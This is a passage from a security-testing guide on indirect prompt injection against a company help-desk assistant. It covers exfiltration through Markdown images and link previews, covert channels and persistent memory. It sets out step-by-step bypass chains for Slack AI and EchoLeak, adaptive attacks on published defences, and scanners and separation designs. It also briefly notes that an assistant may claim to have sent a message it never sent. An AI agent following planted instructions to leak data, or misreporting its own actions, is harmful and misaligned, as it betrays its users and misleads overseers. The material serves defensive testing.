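| Retrieved | Model does not obey | The model resisted this text, though another wording might succeed |
| Not retrieved | Model obeys | Only the search kept the attack out |
| Not retrieved | Model does not obey | This text failed at both steps, which says little about a better one |

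The third result is the easiest to misread, because the employee sees a normal answer and the company may assume the model is safe. Suppose a hostile email scores 0.76 for the password question in the worked example. It ranks seventh, just above a clean chunk that scores 0.75, and the model never receives it. A month later, the intranet team deletes two outdated pages that held the chunks scoring 0.88 and 0.83. The email now ranks fifth and goes into the prompt, although the attacker has done nothing new.

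## Generation and action: how retrieved text turns into harm

A hostile email in the prompt causes harm only if the model acts on it and the programs around the model allow the action. The employee may not notice, because an assistant that has just leaked a document can still answer her password question correctly.

### Three outcomes

The planted text may have no effect, change the answer, or make the system send data or take an action. A tester needs different evidence for each outcome.

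| Outcome | What the tester records |
|---|---|
| The model ignores the planted text | The complete prompt, to prove that the text was in it, and the complete output, including any tool calls |
| The answer changes | Several answers to the question with the planted text in the prompt, and several without it |
| Data leaves or the system acts | A trace outside the model, such as a request at the testers' web server, a message in a test mailbox or a changed record |

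The answers generated without the planted text serve as a control, because a model's wording varies from run to run. Confirming the third outcome requires a trace from outside the assistant, because the assistant may write that it has sent a message when it hasn't.

Microsoft (2025), in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as stolen data or an action the user did not intend. Many injections change an answer without causing harm. But if an answer at the help desk contains a false IT telephone number, an employee may later call it and read out a login code, even though the system made no tool call and leaked no data. Testers should therefore report a changed answer as a finding if it could harm someone who trusted it.

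### Ways out of the system

Most chat windows display Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, as formatted text with images and links. An injected instruction can make the model write an image address that points to the attacker's server and ends with stolen data. The employee's browser requests the image to display it, and the request delivers the data. A link can carry data in the same way, but only if the employee clicks it, so the attacker also has to give her a convincing reason to click.

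The help desk's assistant can also send messages. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) describes how link previews can leak data despite a rule against outside recipients. Chat platforms such as Slack and Discord fetch any link that someone posts to show a title and a preview image. If the assistant posts a link containing private data to a colleague, the preview request can deliver the data to the attacker even if the colleague never opens the link. Programs that post to Slack can switch off previews for their own messages. A tester can check whether the platform still fetches links by having the assistant send a colleague's test account a harmless link to the testers' server.

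Some assistants have tools that request web pages or publish text, and the company may have no record of a leak through them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden instructions in an email told the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address that contained that data. Its discoverers reported that the attack worked every time in repeated controlled tests. The request came from the service's side, so the user's browser and the company's device monitoring could both miss it. A tester who relied on browser and device logs might have reported no leak, but a server set up to receive the request would have recorded it.

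Microsoft also warns of covert channels, in which the attacker learns something from whether the assistant uses a tool. Suppose an outsider can see whether the help desk replies to a ticket. Each reply or silence can convey one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, so 20 bits are enough to identify it. The attack would be slow and would require the assistant to follow instructions reliably, but a filter that scans the replies would not flag them.

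Citations affect whether anyone notices an attack. If the model chooses which sources to cite, planted text can influence that choice. A program outside the model can instead list every chunk in the prompt. Testers should compare the sources shown to the user with the retrieval log, and report any missing source as a separate finding.

Some companies require a person to approve each action. Microsoft's example is Copilot in Outlook, which can draft an email but leaves the user to send it. Microsoft considers this very effective, though less convenient. Its value at the help desk would depend on what the approval window shows. If the window shows only "Send update to Priya?", the employee can confirm the recipient but can't see that a link in the message contains someone else's data.

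### Text that survives the deletion of its source

An injection can outlast the document that carried it if the assistant writes something that the pipeline later retrieves. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) describes long-term memory that stores an agent's past experience as embeddings and searches them when needed, much as RAG searches documents. Such a memory is in effect a second corpus that the assistant helps write.

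At the help desk, replies filed in the ticket archive could have the same effect. A reply that repeats the false telephone number answers the exact question an employee asked, so it will probably rank well when someone else asks the same thing. After four colleagues ask, the filed replies could fill four of the five places in the prompt. They would also list the company's own assistant as their source.

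A tester can check for this in three steps:

1. Plant a ticket with a false but harmless fact, such as an invented room number for the IT department, and ask about it until the assistant repeats it.
2. Delete the ticket, wait for the index to update and confirm that the original chunk has gone.
3. Log in with a different account, start a new session and ask again.

If the fact comes back, the tester should be able to tell from the retrieval and memory logs whether it came from a filed reply, a memory entry or a cache. Using a second account matters because a private memory affects one employee, while a shared archive can mislead all 500. The tester should also repeat the question from the first account, since a memory that belongs only to that account won't appear in the second.

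### Slack AI, 2024

Slack AI answers questions from the messages in a company's Slack workspace. *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, published by the security company PromptArmor in August 2024, demonstrates an attack on it. One user stored an API key, a password that programs use, in a private channel. The attacker, who had an account in the same workspace but no access to that channel, posted an instruction in a public channel with no other members. When the user asked Slack AI for the key, the search fetched both messages. The answer showed a false error message with a link to log in again. The link's address contained the key, which would reach the attacker only if the user clicked.

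The answer cited only the user's private channel, not the attacker's. In a second demonstration, which used a phishing link, Slack AI did cite the attacker's channel, so the citations were not a dependable warning.

Slack first judged the evidence insufficient, pointing out that all members of a workspace can search public channels by design. However, the leak came from combining a public message with a private one in the same prompt. PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. Slack (2024) said that the attack required "very limited and specific circumstances" and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

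### EchoLeak, link by link

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's email, files and chats. The attacker needed no account, and the employee did not have to click anything. Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found the flaw and describes the steps of the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025).

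| Step in the attack | Control or obstacle | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot retrieves an outsider's email | Competition from the employee's other documents | The email was long and covered many office topics, with the instructions repeated under each, so its chunks matched many questions |
| The instructions reach the model | Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions | The email addressed a human reader and never mentioned AI |
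| The model writes an outside address with company data in it | A filter that removed outside links from answers | The filter missed a less common Markdown notation for links |
| The address receives a request | The need for the employee to click | The model wrote an image, which the browser tried to load automatically |
| The browser contacts an outside server | A content security policy, the browser's list of sites from which the page may load images | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch an outside address on request |
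| The employee looks at the sources | Copilot's references to the documents it used | The email asked its reader not to mention it |

Copilot searched with the employee's permissions, so it read only documents she could open. Ravia calls the central fault an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source made the model use trusted data without the user's consent. This is a form of the confused deputy problem, because a stranger's email led Copilot to misuse the employee's permissions.

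Aim Labs' first image failed because the attacker's server was not on the browser's list of allowed addresses. The researchers then found a SharePoint service on the list that would make the request, but only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. They completed the chain with a Teams service that had no such condition. A tester who stopped when the browser blocked the first image would have recorded that the control worked, which was true for that address but not for requests made through SharePoint or Teams.

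Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), confirms that an unauthorised attacker could make Copilot disclose information over a network. It rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rates it 7.5. The advisory says that Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, customers need not do anything and nobody had exploited it. It does not describe the individual steps of the attack, so those details come mainly from Aim Labs' account.

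According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers could not install a fix themselves. Ravia says that, as far as Aim Labs knows, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Microsoft says customers can use sensitivity labels and data-loss rules to control which files Copilot uses. Both statements can be true if such rules would have limited what an attacker could steal without preventing the attack.

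*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the EchoLeak attack as the first known case of prompt injection being used for actual data theft from a production AI system. That claim is too broad, since PromptArmor had shown data leaving Slack AI ten months before EchoLeak became public, and both were researchers' demonstrations. EchoLeak is more plausibly new because it worked without the user clicking anything or asking to open the attacker's document.

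Microsoft says that when it fixes a reported flaw, it also looks for variants, and that it uses rules that do not depend on the model to block known routes for data to leave the system. Such rules can give a firm guarantee, but only for the cases they cover. The link filter that EchoLeak bypassed did not cover every notation for a link. Microsoft's later record, *CVE-2026-42824*, describes another flaw that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information through Copilot. Microsoft had also fixed this flaw before publishing the record. It is unclear from the record whether the attack route resembled EchoLeak's.

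For the help desk, testers can check the display separately from the model. They could feed the chat window prepared answers that embed an image from their own server in each markup format the window supports, then watch the server for requests. If the window loads any of the images, there is a path for leaking data, even if the current model refuses every instruction to use it.

### When the answer itself is the leak

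An attacker who can question an assistant directly may not need to plant anything. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, November 2026) describes a test by the security company Quarkslab of a customer-support assistant in a client's pre-production environment. In the first 129 attempts, the testers asked the assistant about itself, disguising their questions in many ways, including as fake debugging records and false tool results. None of these attempts produced a leak.

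The testers then stopped asking for secrets and instead asked the assistant an ordinary customer's question, requesting the answer as raw JSON. The first attempt failed, but the second, number 131 overall, produced a leak. The assistant eventually disclosed its tool calls and their arguments, the retrieved documents with their metadata, the output of its safety classifier and internal procedures for support staff. It never revealed its system prompt. The testers then used a small script to collect the knowledge base subject by subject.

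El Yadini demonstrates the method on a mock health insurer's assistant running GPT-4.1 mini, because the client's system is confidential and Quarkslab did not know which model it used. The mock system is simpler than the real one, and the demonstration shows how the leak works but does not measure how often the method would succeed.

El Yadini argues that filtering the output is the only reliable fix. The protection in the system prompt covered only questions about the assistant, so the model had no reason to refuse a question about an insurance claim, and the requested format then brought the internal data into the answer. Developers could add a rule against JSON, but a user could ask for another format. A program that checks the finished answer works however the user phrased the question. El Yadini does not blame LangChain, the framework used to build the assistant, because the server in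 the mock system passed the model's output to the user unchanged.

Developers can keep some material out of the prompt. A model that answers customers has no obvious need for the classifier's verdicts, and customers' questions need not search staff procedures. But the model does need some retrieved text in order to answer, and the check for that text has to come at the output. The check also has to catch translated or encoded text, which a simple search for forbidden phrases would miss.

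Testers of the help desk could ask the same ordinary questions three times, requesting the answers as prose, as a table and as JSON, and compare each answer with the log. Any document name, reader list or whole chunk that appears in an answer but is normally hidden by the chat window would count as a finding.

### A second way in, according to Rein Security

SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* describes a different gap, which the security vendor Rein Security reported in an unnamed retailer's shopping assistant. The chat had an intent filter meant to limit conversations to shopping. Rein says that instructions entered in the app's ordinary search field, which had weaker checks, bypassed this filter.

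Rein claims that its researchers made the product-comparison feature retrieve outside content they controlled, obtained parts of the internal prompt and details of the tools, and then ran their own code in the agent's backend. It also says it found Google Maps keys in the app's network traffic. Rein reported the flaws on 13 March 2026 and said they were still unfixed on 16 July, 125 days later.

Because Rein withheld the retailer's name, outsiders can't check these claims, and the most serious one, running code on the backend, needs the most evidence. Rein also uses the case to argue that companies should monitor what agents do internally as well as the text going in and out, and as a security vendor it has a commercial reason to favour that conclusion. The claim about the search field is more modest and easy to test on other systems. A tester can list every field, form and API that leads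 to the model, then send each one a request that the chat refuses.

### Assistants that search more than once

A basic RAG pipeline searches once per question. In an agentic system, the model decides when to search, reads the results and may search again with a new query. Mishra and colleagues write the effect of each search as

M(t+1) = M(t) ∪ o(t),

where M(t) is the agent's working memory at step t and o(t) is what the search returned. In this basic form, nothing leaves the memory before the task ends, so a chunk planted at step 2 can still influence a tool call at step 9.

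Each search is also another chance to retrieve planted text. If a single search returns it with probability r, and the searches are independent, the probability that at least one of n searches returns it is

1 − (1 − r)^n.

If each search has a 5 percent chance of retrieving a planted chunk, eight independent searches have a 34 percent chance of retrieving at least one. Searches within one task are usually related, so the actual chance may be lower. But a planted chunk can also influence the next query. A false ticket might list the guide to a certain error code as the place to find the solution. The agent might then search for that code and find a second planted document that would never have matched the employee's question.

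Testers need logs of every step, in sequence. They should also test the same planted text at an early step and a late one, because the model may respond to it differently after it has gathered other evidence.

### Published injection rates in 2026

Many of the attack success rates in research papers come from models that companies have since replaced. Developers now publish figures for newer models, though they use different tests. Anthropic used a benchmark it developed with the security company Gray Swan and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to TechFeed, the benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks covering coding, tool use and operating graphical interfaces. Schneier (2026) quotes the results in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

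| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2 percent for Opus 5 and 0.5 percent for Opus 4.8. Anthropic helped build the benchmark and published the comparison, in which its own models lead, so independent replication would be useful.

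In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks and an average of 3.77 percent of indirect ones, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The other two versions, Terra and Luna, did slightly better than Sol on indirect attacks, at 3.32 and 2.94 percent, but worse than Sol on Anthropic's benchmark. A company choosing between the versions could reach opposite conclusions from the two tests.

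Even for one model, the attack success rate depends heavily on the attacker and the task. VentureBeat reports that in coding tasks, an attacker that adapted to the model succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03 percent of single attempts, about 14 times the rate on the benchmark. Additional safeguards reduced this to 2.09 percent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser test scenarios.

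An attacker's chance of success rises with repeated attempts, but more slowly than it would if the attempts were independent. Single attempts against Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8 percent of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. At that rate, independent attempts would give an attacker a better than 99 percent chance of success after 25 tries. VentureBeat reports a measured rate of 78.6 percent after 200 attempts. The difference is probably because some scenarios were much harder to attack than others. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

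Older figures can mislead in the other direction. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers succeeded against that 2025 model 33.6 percent of the time within ten attempts. That test was also by Gray Swan but used particularly strong attacks, so progress doesn't explain the whole gap between 33.6 and 2.0 percent. Newer models need their own figures too. According to OpenAI's safety overview, GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, but refusing a user's harmful request is a different skill from ignoring an instruction in a retrieved email.

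The help desk's rate could be higher or lower than any of these, depending on which model it runs, what its tools can do and how its prompt presents retrieved text. A model that rarely follows injected instructions is still poorly protected against planted falsehoods that contain no instruction, such as the false security certification that Claude repeated in Li's trials.

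## Why settings and filters miss some injection paths

An outsider's email can have the effect its sender wants even when every control at the help desk works exactly as configured. Four causes could explain this. The email may arrive after the review. The reviewer and the model may read different versions of it. The injection path may run through several components that each pass their own check. And nobody can tell from a model's settings how it will respond to a text. Tracing one email from the mailbox to its effect shows how much each cause explains.

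### One email and seven settings

Suppose a reviewer has confirmed all the help desk's controls, including a rule that the assistant can't message outside addresses. Support staff can add a note to a customer's ticket by messaging an internal address, and the ticket system then emails the note to the customer.

A customer with an open ticket writes to the shared mailbox about remote-access software that rejects new passwords. He gives some sound advice and politely asks whoever deals with the problem to add the current workaround to his ticket. Three weeks later, an employee asks the assistant why the software rejects her password. The search returns the customer's email as the fourth result, along with an intranet page that gives the internal address of a backup login server. The assistant answers her question correctly and offers to update the ticket.

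| Component | What the company set it to do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mail filter | Block malware and known injection phrases | The email contained neither |
| Parser | Drop text that a reader cannot see | All the text was visible |
| Search | Return only chunks that the employee may read | She may read all five |
| Chat window | Load no outside images | The answer contained none |
| Approval step | Ask before sending a message | She approved an update that looked routine |
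| Sending program | Refuse outside recipients | The recipient was the ticket system's internal address |
| Ticket system | Email new notes to the customer | The customer received the server's address |

Nothing malfunctioned. The sending program blocks outside recipients, but the ticket system is meant to write to them, and a different team probably runs it. The path also depends on the model treating a customer's request as part of its job, which no row of the table covers.

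### How much each cause explains

The email, like most emails, arrived after the review. If the help desk's mailbox receives 200 emails each working day, the corpus gains 3,000 unreviewed documents in three weeks. A review of content can't catch emails that arrive later, but a rule about recipients applies to them too. A reviewer who had noticed what the ticket system does with notes could therefore have used such a rule to block the injection path before the customer wrote.

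Hidden text is common on the web, though it played no part here. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) cites a survey by Khodayari and colleagues that confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 web pages, roughly 70 percent of them in parts of the page that a browser does not display. A reviewer can largely solve this problem by reading the parser's output instead of the page.

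Even then, the reviewer reads one document at a time, while the model receives five chunks and a question together. Rai gives the example of an order to delete all previous output, which is normal in a disk-utility manual but malicious in a news story that an assistant has retrieved. Similarly, the customer's request looks harmless in the mailbox and becomes dangerous only when the model receives it alongside an internal page.

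The route through the ticket system explains most of this leak. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, demonstrated the same kind of gap between AI agents. They connected an agent that read a database, one that sent notifications and one that coordinated the other two. Each agent used CaMeL, a design in which a planning model reads the user's request and writes a program of actions, while a separate model with no tools reads untrusted text. An instruction hidden in the database therefore can't change what the database agent does.

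A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address. This instruction did not change which programs the database agent and the coordinator ran. But the coordinator copied the summary, including the planted instruction, into its message to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treats the coordinator's messages as requests from its user, so it wrote a program that sent the data to both the colleague and the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering".

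They also prove that securing each agent separately does not secure a system of two or more agents if any tool returns untrusted text. The proof assumes only that users can make fairly ordinary requests, at least one of which will make an agent pass what it has read to another agent as an instruction. Since this result needed no attack, the flaw comes from checking components one at a time, and a broader review can find it. At the help desk, a reviewer could have found the gap on paper by tracing the route from the mailbox to the customer.

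No document records how the model responds to an attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the same 949 attack cases against five models, with the same tools and without CaMeL.

| Model | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% |

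A reviewer comparing these five systems would have seen little difference except the model's name. Capability does not predict the result either. Flash Lite resisted far more attacks than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because it often fails to complete tasks, including injected ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against taking GPT-5.5's zero as general immunity, since it may reflect the attacks in the benchmark. Someone has to run the model with the help desk's own prompt to learn how it treats the customer's email.

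### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Companies often add a filter or a more careful prompt because they can't predict the model's response. Developers usually test such defences on a fixed set of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which change in response to each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had reported success rates near zero.

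All the attacks follow the same kind of loop as Guy's automated search, in which the results of each batch of texts guide the next. Nasr and colleagues used four versions of it:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to choose which tokens to replace.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding texts that work.
- Search has a language model rewrite the most promising texts, generation after generation.
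- Human attackers revise texts by judgement. More than 500 people took part in a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

Two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, protect against users who try to extract harmful content. The other ten address prompt injection.

| Defence | How it is supposed to work | Result of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text | Above 95% success |
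| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Success in every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and Model Armor | A separate model flags suspicious text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | A separate model flags suspicious text | 71% |
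| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret key | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task, about the same as with no defence |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching show the largest contrast between fixed and adaptive attacks. The attack success rate was as low as 1 percent on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted instructions, but rose above 95 percent with the adaptive search. Both defences make the user's task more prominent, on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from it. The search found texts that presented the attacker's action as a step the model had to complete before doing the user's task. Repeating the user's request does nothing to stop such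 a text and may make it more effective.

A filter can also miss the customer's email, which contains no threat and no order to ignore anything. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful attack texts were not obviously harmful, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block many genuine documents.

The human contestants beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, they succeeded 100 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the automated search. The human figure combines the results of hundreds of motivated people, so it doesn't show what one hired tester would find in a week.

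Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers large budgets because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. Their reinforcement-learning attack made 160 attempts on each test case, in 32 sessions of five. The reported success rates come from such searches, so they overstate the chance that a single hostile email will work. They also can't be used to rank the defences, because each was tested on its original benchmark or a similar one.

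The main experiments tested each defence alone. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several filters combined, but they give no separate rates for this. In a real pipeline, the attacker's text must also get through parsing and retrieval.

The attackers in the filter tests received much more feedback than the help desk's customer would. Their search received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt, while someone who emails the mailbox may get no reply. Withholding this feedback offers little protection if the company uses a filter that anyone can download, because an attacker can practise on a private copy. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. These will probably be the most common kind the help desk receives, so a filter is worth having as long as nothing important depends on it alone.

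There is also a theoretical argument that a perfect defence inside the model is impossible. Pant and Lohani (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text using only the model's internal representations of it. If the two kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV),

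where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sets of representations are distributed identically and 1 when they don't overlap at all. At a TV of 0.98, even the best possible method would be wrong once in 100 cases. The error is zero only when there is no overlap. This preprint by two independent researchers supports David C's view that the problem is in the technology, but the formula doesn't show how large the error is in any actual model. It also applies only to models without an enforced separation between the two kinds of text.

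### Scanning the corpus for planted documents

A scanner can also look for planted documents before the model answers a question. Three scanners from 2026 look for quite different things. *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems* (Levi, 2026) presents the earliest.

| Scanner | What it flags | Attacks missed | False alarms | Adaptive attacks tried |
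|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanBase (May) | Groups of three or more very similar documents | 0 to 34%, depending on the attack | 1.9% on average | Yes |
| Rai's small model (October) | Instructions in retrieved text that do not fit the question | 0.6% on its own test data | 2.6% | No |
| Levi's detector (March) | Retrieved text that makes the model's summary statistically unusual | 19.5% | Not properly measured | No |

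Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanBase*, start from the observation that attackers often plant several texts about the same question, to fill more of the top-K. Their scanner links each document to its ten nearest neighbours by embedding and keeps only the unusually strong links. If the average similarity of the links is μ and their standard deviation is σ, a link survives only if its similarity exceeds

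μ + 2.5σ.

The scanner flags any group of three or more documents as malicious if they all remain linked to one another. It can also catch planted falsehoods because it does not look for instructions. On a corpus of Wikipedia text, it cut the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 97 to 6 percent.

Jin and colleagues then attacked their own scanner, CleanBase. An attacker who knew the method but not its settings had a language model reword the planted documents to make them less alike, and CleanBase missed 20 percent of them. An attacker who knew every detail, including the embedding models, got 96 percent past it. This second attacker's disguised documents were less effective. With Llama 2, a model from 2023, the attack's average success rate without any scanner fell from 49 to 39 percent. But CleanBase reduced that only to 37 percent, so it gave almost no protection against the disguised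 version.

An attacker can also plant just one or two documents, which CleanBase can't detect because it needs a group of three. In one test, an attack with two documents succeeded 29 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for five. Chen and colleagues' MIRAGE attack uses a single document, as does the help desk's customer.

Rai's detector would read the employee's question and the retrieved text together, just before the model answers. A large language model wrote the 5,233 training and test examples, a second checked the labels, and Rai trained a small model on those where the two agreed. This model caught 99.4 percent of the attacks in the test data. To test whether it used the context, Rai put the same sentence in a harmless document and in a hostile one. The small model judged both correctly in 75 percent of 120 pairs, compared with 54 percent for Protect AI's filter and 17.5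 percent for a keyword filter.

The 99.4 percent figure comes from test data made by the same generator as the training examples, using some of the same attack templates. On 300 passages from PoisonedRAG, which contain false facts but no instructions, the detector caught two (0.7 percent). The untrained version of the same model caught 14.3 percent. Rai acknowledges this weakness and recommends a separate fact check. The detector adds about 0.3 to 0.4 seconds to each request, which employees would probably tolerate.

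Levi's detector has the model summarise a set of retrieved documents, then compares the model's uncertainty, its internal activity and the summary's embedding with those for clean sets. The detector missed 486 of 2,496 cases. Levi describes the study as preliminary, and it used too few clean sets to measure false alarms.

False alarms matter because planted documents are rare. At CleanBase's average rate, a scan of the help desk's 40,000 documents would flag about 760 genuine ones. If checking each one takes two minutes, the staff would need about 25 hours to find a handful of planted texts. At the 27.9 percent average that Jin and colleagues measured for PromptGuard, it would flag 11,160 documents, which would take more than nine 40-hour weeks to check.

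These rates also depend heavily on the corpus. PromptGuard's ranged from 0.3 percent on scientific abstracts to 57.5 percent on one Wikipedia collection, and Rai measured 69 percent on text that included ordinary instructions. The help desk's corpus is mostly instructions. It also contains forwarded threads and templated tickets, which CleanBase could flag as planted groups. The company should therefore measure false alarms on its own documents before letting any scanner delete them.

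### Controls that do not depend on the text

The evidence so far is against controls that judge what a text means. A company could argue that it doesn't need to judge the text if it limits what the assistant can do. Suppose the sending program refuses the ticket system's internal address. As in the payroll example, the assistant then can't add the note, whatever the email says and whichever model the company runs. A reviewer can verify this without an attack.

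*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) separates what can reach an agent from what the affected process can reach afterwards, such as tools, data and credentials. A company with an open mailbox has little control over what reaches the agent, but a good deal over what the process can reach. Limiting that access seems the right approach for the help desk's most damaging actions, and the company should work on those limits before it buys another filter.

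The reply is weaker when the list of ways data can leave is incomplete. The help desk had a firm rule against outside recipients, but the customer's note left through a system the rule did not cover. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's link filter and browser rules in much the same way. A limit also can't distinguish a good use of a permitted action from a bad one. If support staff need the assistant to update tickets, the company can't just remove that ability.

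Designs that separate trusted instructions from untrusted data try to solve this by controlling what can choose the action. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains that these designs restrict text based on its source rather than its content. One mechanism keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions. The other, information-flow control, labels each piece of data and blocks data with the wrong label from sensitive actions.

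With CaMeL, the help desk would handle the employee's password question as follows:

1. The planning model receives her question but none of the retrieved chunks. It writes a short program that searches the corpus, has the reading model compose an answer from the results and displays the answer.
2. The reading model receives the five chunks, including the customer's email. It can write text but has no tools.
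3. The program displays the answer and stops. It contains no step that updates a ticket, and the email can't add one.

If she had asked the assistant to update the ticket, the program would have included that step, and the email could then have influenced the note's text. To protect the server's address, the company would also need a labelling rule that keeps text from internal pages out of notes sent to customers.

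In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), whatever a model writes takes on the labels of everything it has read, so an answer based on four intranet pages and one outside email counts as both internal and untrusted. As with metadata filters, the labels have to come from something the attacker can't fake, such as a sender address authenticated by a mail server. They fail when staff paste a customer's text into an intranet page.

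### What separation achieves and what it costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tasks among groups of cooperating agents. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9 percent of cases with no defence and 0.2 percent when each agent used CaMeL separately. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL involved boundary laundering. The researchers then extended the design so that one agent passes instructions and data to another through separate channels, and an interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. No attack succeeded against this version.

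These attacks were fixed, so the zeros alone are no more convincing than the 1 percent for Spotlighting. The design is better evidence, because an adaptive attacker can improve a text's wording but can't use it to influence a planning model that never receives the text. This holds only if the interpreter has no flaws, and nobody has yet published an attack on it comparable to the search by Nasr and colleagues. CaMeL was not among their 12 defences, and five of the people who broke those defences had also helped design CaMeL, so an attempt by an outside team would be valuable.

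The guarantee is also narrower than readers might infer from the figures. Untrusted text can still affect which of its allowed actions the program takes, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering. If the help desk's program alerts an engineer whenever an email describes an urgent fault, any outsider can trigger the alert. A false telephone number also gets through, because the reading model is meant to repeat what the documents contain.

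These defenses make agents considerably less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues used 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a test of professional tasks for cooperating agents, after removing 29 that no agent could complete as written. Using CaMeL on each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. Adding separate channels between the agents lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. The loss may therefore keep shrinking as models improve.

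Much of the difficulty is that CaMeL's planning model has to write code for search results it has not seen, whereas an ordinary agent reads a result before deciding what to do next. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of the output format to every tool before the design worked reasonably well. At the help desk, a simple question about passwords should cause little trouble, but a request to follow whatever steps the intranet gives for a particular laptop would be much harder, because the planning model can't see those steps when it writes the code.

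*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) raises the same problem for agents that learn to use a new program from its documentation or follow links on a web page. These agents have to follow instructions they find in data. Separating instructions from data, if developers can achieve it, would therefore prevent many injections but probably not all.

Defences that train or prompt a model to resist injections can also make it omit information the user needs, and ordinary scores may not show this. *Security--Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) presents a benchmark that distinguishes three responses to an instruction in the data: the model carries it out, treats it as part of the material, or omits it. Most tests count the last two as successful defence. But if an employee asks for a summary of an email in which a supplier requests a reply by Friday, a model that omits the request has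 resisted an instruction and given her a worse summary. Testers can check for this by planting harmless requests that a correct summary has to include.

Pressure to recover lost usefulness can weaken a design after the company installs it. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that information-flow systems often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and that reviewers must scrutinise each relaxation. At the help desk, an engineer might let the planning model read intranet pages so that it can follow the laptop instructions. The settings would show one more trusted source, written only by staff, and a reviewer might well approve it. But if a support agent had pasted a customer's text into one of those pages, that text would then reach the model that chooses the actions.

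## What a test result shows

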